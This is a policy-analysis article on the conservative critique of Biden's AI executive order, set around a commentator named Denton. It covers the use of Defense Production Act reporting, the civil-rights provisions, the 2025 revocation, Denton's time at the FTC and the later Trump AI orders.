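If rules like these helped established companies keep their lead, developers might keep their training runs just below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or sell themselves to a larger company as they neared it. Developers subject to such a rule might also release fewer open-weight models than similar developers elsewhere. The order produced almost no data on these effects because its reporting system barely operated.

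Concentration in the AI industry has causes other than regulation, so a rise in it would not by itself show that such rules favor large companies. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) attributes the power of the largest AI companies to their control of computing power, data and distribution. ProMarket gives the example of OpenAI's reported $250 million deal for News Corp's archives, which a poorer rival could not match.

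Privacy law offers better evidence. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15 percent soon after the European Union's data-protection regulation took effect in 2018. They also found that the supplier market became about 17 percent more concentrated, which benefited Google. So regulation can favor a dominant company, as Denton feared. But the European regulation applied to companies of every size, while the order's reporting duty exempted nearly all companies.

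## Emergency powers, equity provisions and the 2025 revocation

In early 2024 the conservative campaign against the order concentrated on Biden's use of emergency powers to make companies report on their largest models, an issue Denton did not raise in any of his known comments. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (26 January 2024) describes technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and activists attacking this use of the powers.

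Another common objection was that the order's equity provisions would politicize AI. Denton came closer to making this objection, but only in articles about other subjects.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War so that the government could make private industry produce what the military needed. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, explains the Act's main parts. Title I lets the president put defense contracts ahead of a company's other orders, and Title III funds new production capacity through loans and subsidies. Title VII contains various supporting powers, including one that lets the president demand reports and inspect records when this is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. The same provision lets him collect information for studies of whether American industry can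 support national defense.

Section 4.2 of the order used this power to collect information, not to make any company build or deliver anything. Biden justified the reports as a way to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and critical infrastructure. That wording follows the Act, which aims to keep essential supplies available.

Critics objected to the order's use of emergency powers at a House subcommittee hearing on 21 March 2024, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired it, said that the country was not at war and that AI would not go away, so the new powers had "no logical sunset". She cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general, who argued that the Defense Production Act lets the government promote production but not regulate a new technology.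 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head". Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried about the separation of powers, since Congress was still debating what AI policy to adopt.

In *Chilson Testimony*, his written statement for the Abundance Institute, Chilson (2024) accepted that Biden could direct the government's own use of AI and thought some of those directions were sensible. He objected to the new obligations on private companies.

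Mace's point about war is weak because the Act, in a passage Mehra quotes, covers defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". Gerald Ford used it to speed up construction of the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and Trump used it to get ventilators made during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Act also has its own sunset, under which most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. Congress let it lapse in 1990.

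Mehra makes a better argument. A president can use the Defense Production Act to demand a report only to carry out the Act's purposes, not just because the information would be useful. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court looked for a clear "nexus" between an executive order and the statute behind it. Presidents have mostly used the Act to obtain tangible goods or expand the capacity to make them, and AI was not in short supply. Mehra applies this standard to both parties and thinks Trump went too far when he used the Act to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic.

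But the brief relies on the wrong passages as evidence of the order's purpose. Its quotations on fraud, discrimination, workers and the labeling of AI content come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle. Under Section 4.2, the government asked companies how they protected their models from theft and whether the models could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Mehra thinks courts would probably defer to Trump if he made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, a requirement close to the one Biden had already imposed.

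Mehra also suggests a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear permission from Congress before the executive branch decides something of great economic or political significance. The brief says compliance costs might be significant but gives no figure. The Commerce Department's low estimate of the reporting work makes it difficult to argue that the economic significance is great.

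The order's defenders at the hearing mostly avoided the legal question. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said in his opening statement that good rules can help innovation, and pointed out that Republican witnesses at an earlier hearing had praised the order. According to AllSides, the administration argued that AI threatened national security seriously enough to warrant using the Act.

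A fuller legal defense would start with the clause on industry studies, which Mehra quotes but barely discusses. The Commerce Department had long used this power to survey industries that supply the military. Its January 2024 survey of AI developers looks similar, if AI models count as part of the industry that supports defense. The permanent system the department later proposed, with its open-ended questions, would have been harder to defend as a study. No court ruled on the matter before Trump rescinded the order.

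Mace also had a practical objection, which she took from John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution. Collecting reports on the country's most valuable models and computing clusters in one place could create a "target list" for foreign hackers. This seems a stronger reason for caution than the argument about war, because the risk would exist even if the reports were legal.

Denton complained that the reports were vague and would achieve little. Both complaints would apply equally if Congress had created the reporting duty. He wanted Congress to pass laws on AI, but that doesn't show he thought Biden lacked the authority to act.

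The Trump administration later took a much broader view of the Defense Production Act. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Making a company supply a product is closer to the Act's original purpose than requiring reports, but it is also far more coercive. Anyone who thought in 2024 that the Act could not support reporting requirements should also doubt that it lets the government dictate the terms on which a company supplies its model.

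### Discrimination law and control of AI outputs

Section 7 of the order directed agencies to apply civil-rights law to automated decisions in areas such as hiring, housing, lending and public benefits. Whether this was ordinary law enforcement or political control depends largely on one's view of disparate impact. Under this legal doctrine, a neutral-looking rule can be discriminatory if it disadvantages one group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended that effect.

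Suppose hiring software passes 60 of every 100 men and 42 of every 100 women, so the women's rate is 70 percent of the men's. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 80 percent as evidence of adverse impact, even if the software has no information about anyone's sex. The employer then has to show that the test is related to the job, or change it.

Defenders of section 7 could say that it applied existing law to AI, since the Supreme Court had accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Critics could answer that such enforcement pushes companies to adjust a model until its results for different groups are closer to equal, even if its original predictions were accurate. At the House Oversight Committee hearing, Thierer said that the order's language on algorithmic discrimination made possible a new regulatory regime that Congress had not authorized.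 Yet Mace, who opposed the order, began by stating the premise that section 7 relied on, that many existing laws already covered AI. Her first example was anti-discrimination statutes.

The enforcement reading fits section 7 better because the section set no rules for what a chatbot may say. The critics' best evidence is outside that section, in the order's definition of red-teaming, which gave "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as an example of the flaws a tester should look for. Developers of the largest models would have had to report the results of tests based on NIST's guidance, so a company might have guessed which answers officials would prefer and trained its model accordingly. That pressure would have been indirect, though, because the order set no standard for those answers.

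Denton made no known comment on section 7. His closest comment is in a May 2024 article, first published in The European Conservative, where he called the partnership between the American and British AI Safety Institutes a "thinly veiled attempt to exert control" over the answers and behavior of AI systems. The Heritage Foundation version gives no example of either institute trying to suppress an answer, and it soon moves to a different complaint about the European Union's AI Act and the burden on open-source developers. Because Denton also conceded that there were "valid concerns about national security", he needed a way to tell a real safety test from a pretext, but he did not offer one.

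Denton's March 2024 article for Compact gives a concrete example. He complained that Google's Gemini chatbot would not produce images of white people and had argued that Elon Musk was worse than Hitler, which he called an "aggressively woke bias". He blamed secrecy, arguing that without access to the training data, the algorithms and how the model reached its decisions, outsiders could not find out where the bias came from or how Google would correct it.

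Google said at the time that it had tuned the image generator to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. So Google caused the problem itself, and section 7 had no rule on generated images. Denton did not blame the order either. His two articles are consistent if he trusted the public but not the government to inspect models, which would also explain why he preferred open models to official testing. But closed models such as Gemini would still need some outside inspection, and the order at least let the government see their developers' own safety tests.

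### The revocation

Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His executive order, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, cancelled dozens of Biden's orders at once and gave no reason specific to AI. The Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's AI order, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology.

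Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, followed three days later. According to DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, its two main instructions gave officials 180 days to write an AI Action Plan and required agencies to review their actions under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. Trump's stated reasons were that existing policies were barriers to innovation and that American AI should be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

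Of Denton's four complaints to Fox News, only the one about the burden on companies resembles these reasons. But Denton also complained that the burden would not produce more accountability or transparency, which Trump's order barely addressed. The order did not discuss whether compute was a good measure of risk, whether the reporting duties were too vague, or whether officials knew enough to oversee the companies. It also left out the argument about the Defense Production Act. Its language about ideological bias resembles Denton's complaint about Gemini, but Denton was accusing Google, while Trump was also criticizing federal policy.

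There is no evidence that Denton influenced the decision. Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign, and his reasons were common among Republicans by then.

The revocation removed the basis for the company reports, but NIST's guidelines and the Commerce Department's report on open-weight models had already been published and remained available for anyone to use. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's guidance on the government's own use of AI, but kept the chief AI officers and required minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses. In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which continued to work on testing AI models. The part of Biden's policy that Chilson had thought lawful, the management of the government's own AI, therefore survived more fully than the duties on private companies.

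The civil-rights statutes behind section 7 also stayed in force, but in April 2025 Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, which removed much of the section's practical effect.

### Denton at the Federal Trade Commission

Denton joined the government three weeks after the revocation. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief* (2025) reports that on 10 February 2025 he announced his appointment as chief technology officer of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection and antitrust law. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described him as one of several new officials skeptical of Big Tech.

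His fullest known remarks on AI in that job come from a workshop on children and technology, in the FTC's *The Attention Economy* (2025). He said he was speaking for himself, not the commission. He discussed chatbots that play fictional characters, which he said companies build into social media or market directly to children. Denton said the conversation turned sexual after "maybe five to six messages" and that most parents had no way of following it. He added that small developers without proper compliance standards made many of these apps, and that nobody knew where they sent the children's messages.

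Denton regretted that nobody had put protections in place earlier, and said lawmakers had to "take a shot at some point" at basic safeguards for children. He also wanted the FTC to hold platforms to the promises in their terms of service. He had recommended this kind of regulation in 2024, aimed at a particular product and harm regardless of the model's size.

It fits less well with some of his other views from that year. He had warned against burdening developers with few resources, but here he considered small developers part of the danger and thought exempting them would leave children unprotected. He had also written that America should not follow Europe on AI, yet at the workshop he cited Europe as proof that companies could let people delete their data. Neither remark directly contradicts his earlier views, since data deletion is a different matter from the AI Act, but both suggest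 he was readier to accept regulation when he could see who was being harmed.

By January 2026 the FTC listed Ian Mason as its acting chief technology officer.

### The federal orders of 2025 and 2026

On 23 July 2025 the White House released the AI Action Plan with three executive orders (Jenner & Block, *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders*, 2025). The plan encouraged open-weight models, as Denton had wanted.

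One of the three orders, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that meet the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It applies to government purchases, not to chatbots sold to the public. Vendors can meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt, the standing instructions its developer gives it.

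The order partly addresses Denton's complaint about Gemini. An agency can refuse a model that distorts history, and the disclosures may reveal some of the developer's choices, but they do not have to reveal the training data, which was the first thing Denton wanted to know about. The order also revives his May 2024 worry that governments want to control what AI systems say, because officials now have to judge whether a model is neutral. "Neutrality" is at least as open to interpretation as the reporting terms Denton called "loosely defined", and a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to guess what the current administration means by it.

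The administration has since tried to extend the idea beyond its own purchases. In December 2025 Trump directed the FTC to explain how consumer-protection law applies when states require companies to alter truthful AI outputs. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) dates the resulting proposal to 1 July 2026. Under the proposal, a company that distorts its model's outputs for undisclosed ideological reasons could be deceiving its customers (FTC, 2026). The commission cited Colorado's AI law as an example of a state apparently coercing companies into such changes. Mason had replaced Denton by then, and nothing connects Denton with the proposal.

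In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". This is Denton's argument from May 2024, now directed at a Republican administration. The FTC's proposal also follows section 7 in applying an existing statute to AI without waiting for Congress. Jipping and Malcolm, two Heritage lawyers, raised a related objection to the December order in *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*. They argued that a national AI policy should respect the states' constitutional role, and that legislation could settle more clearly where federal law overrides state law.

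On 2 June 2026 Trump signed another order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models. The White House said it was not mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, but The Blaze, a conservative outlet, called it "the regulation that will not say its name".

The reviews meet some of Denton's objections to Biden's order. They select models by capability, which tracks danger more closely than a count of operations does, though he asked for a rule on uses. A company that finds the process too burdensome can decline. Government reviewers who examine a model may also learn more than officials who read a company's report, which would reduce the information gap he complained about.

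Denton's prediction of "selective, inconsistent enforcement" applies more strongly to a voluntary review than it did to Biden's order in 2024. The order's numerical threshold left officials little choice about who had to report. A voluntary review depends more on what officials ask for and what a company expects to happen if it refuses. The administration's use of export controls against two Anthropic models gives a developer good reason to think that refusing could hurt its business.
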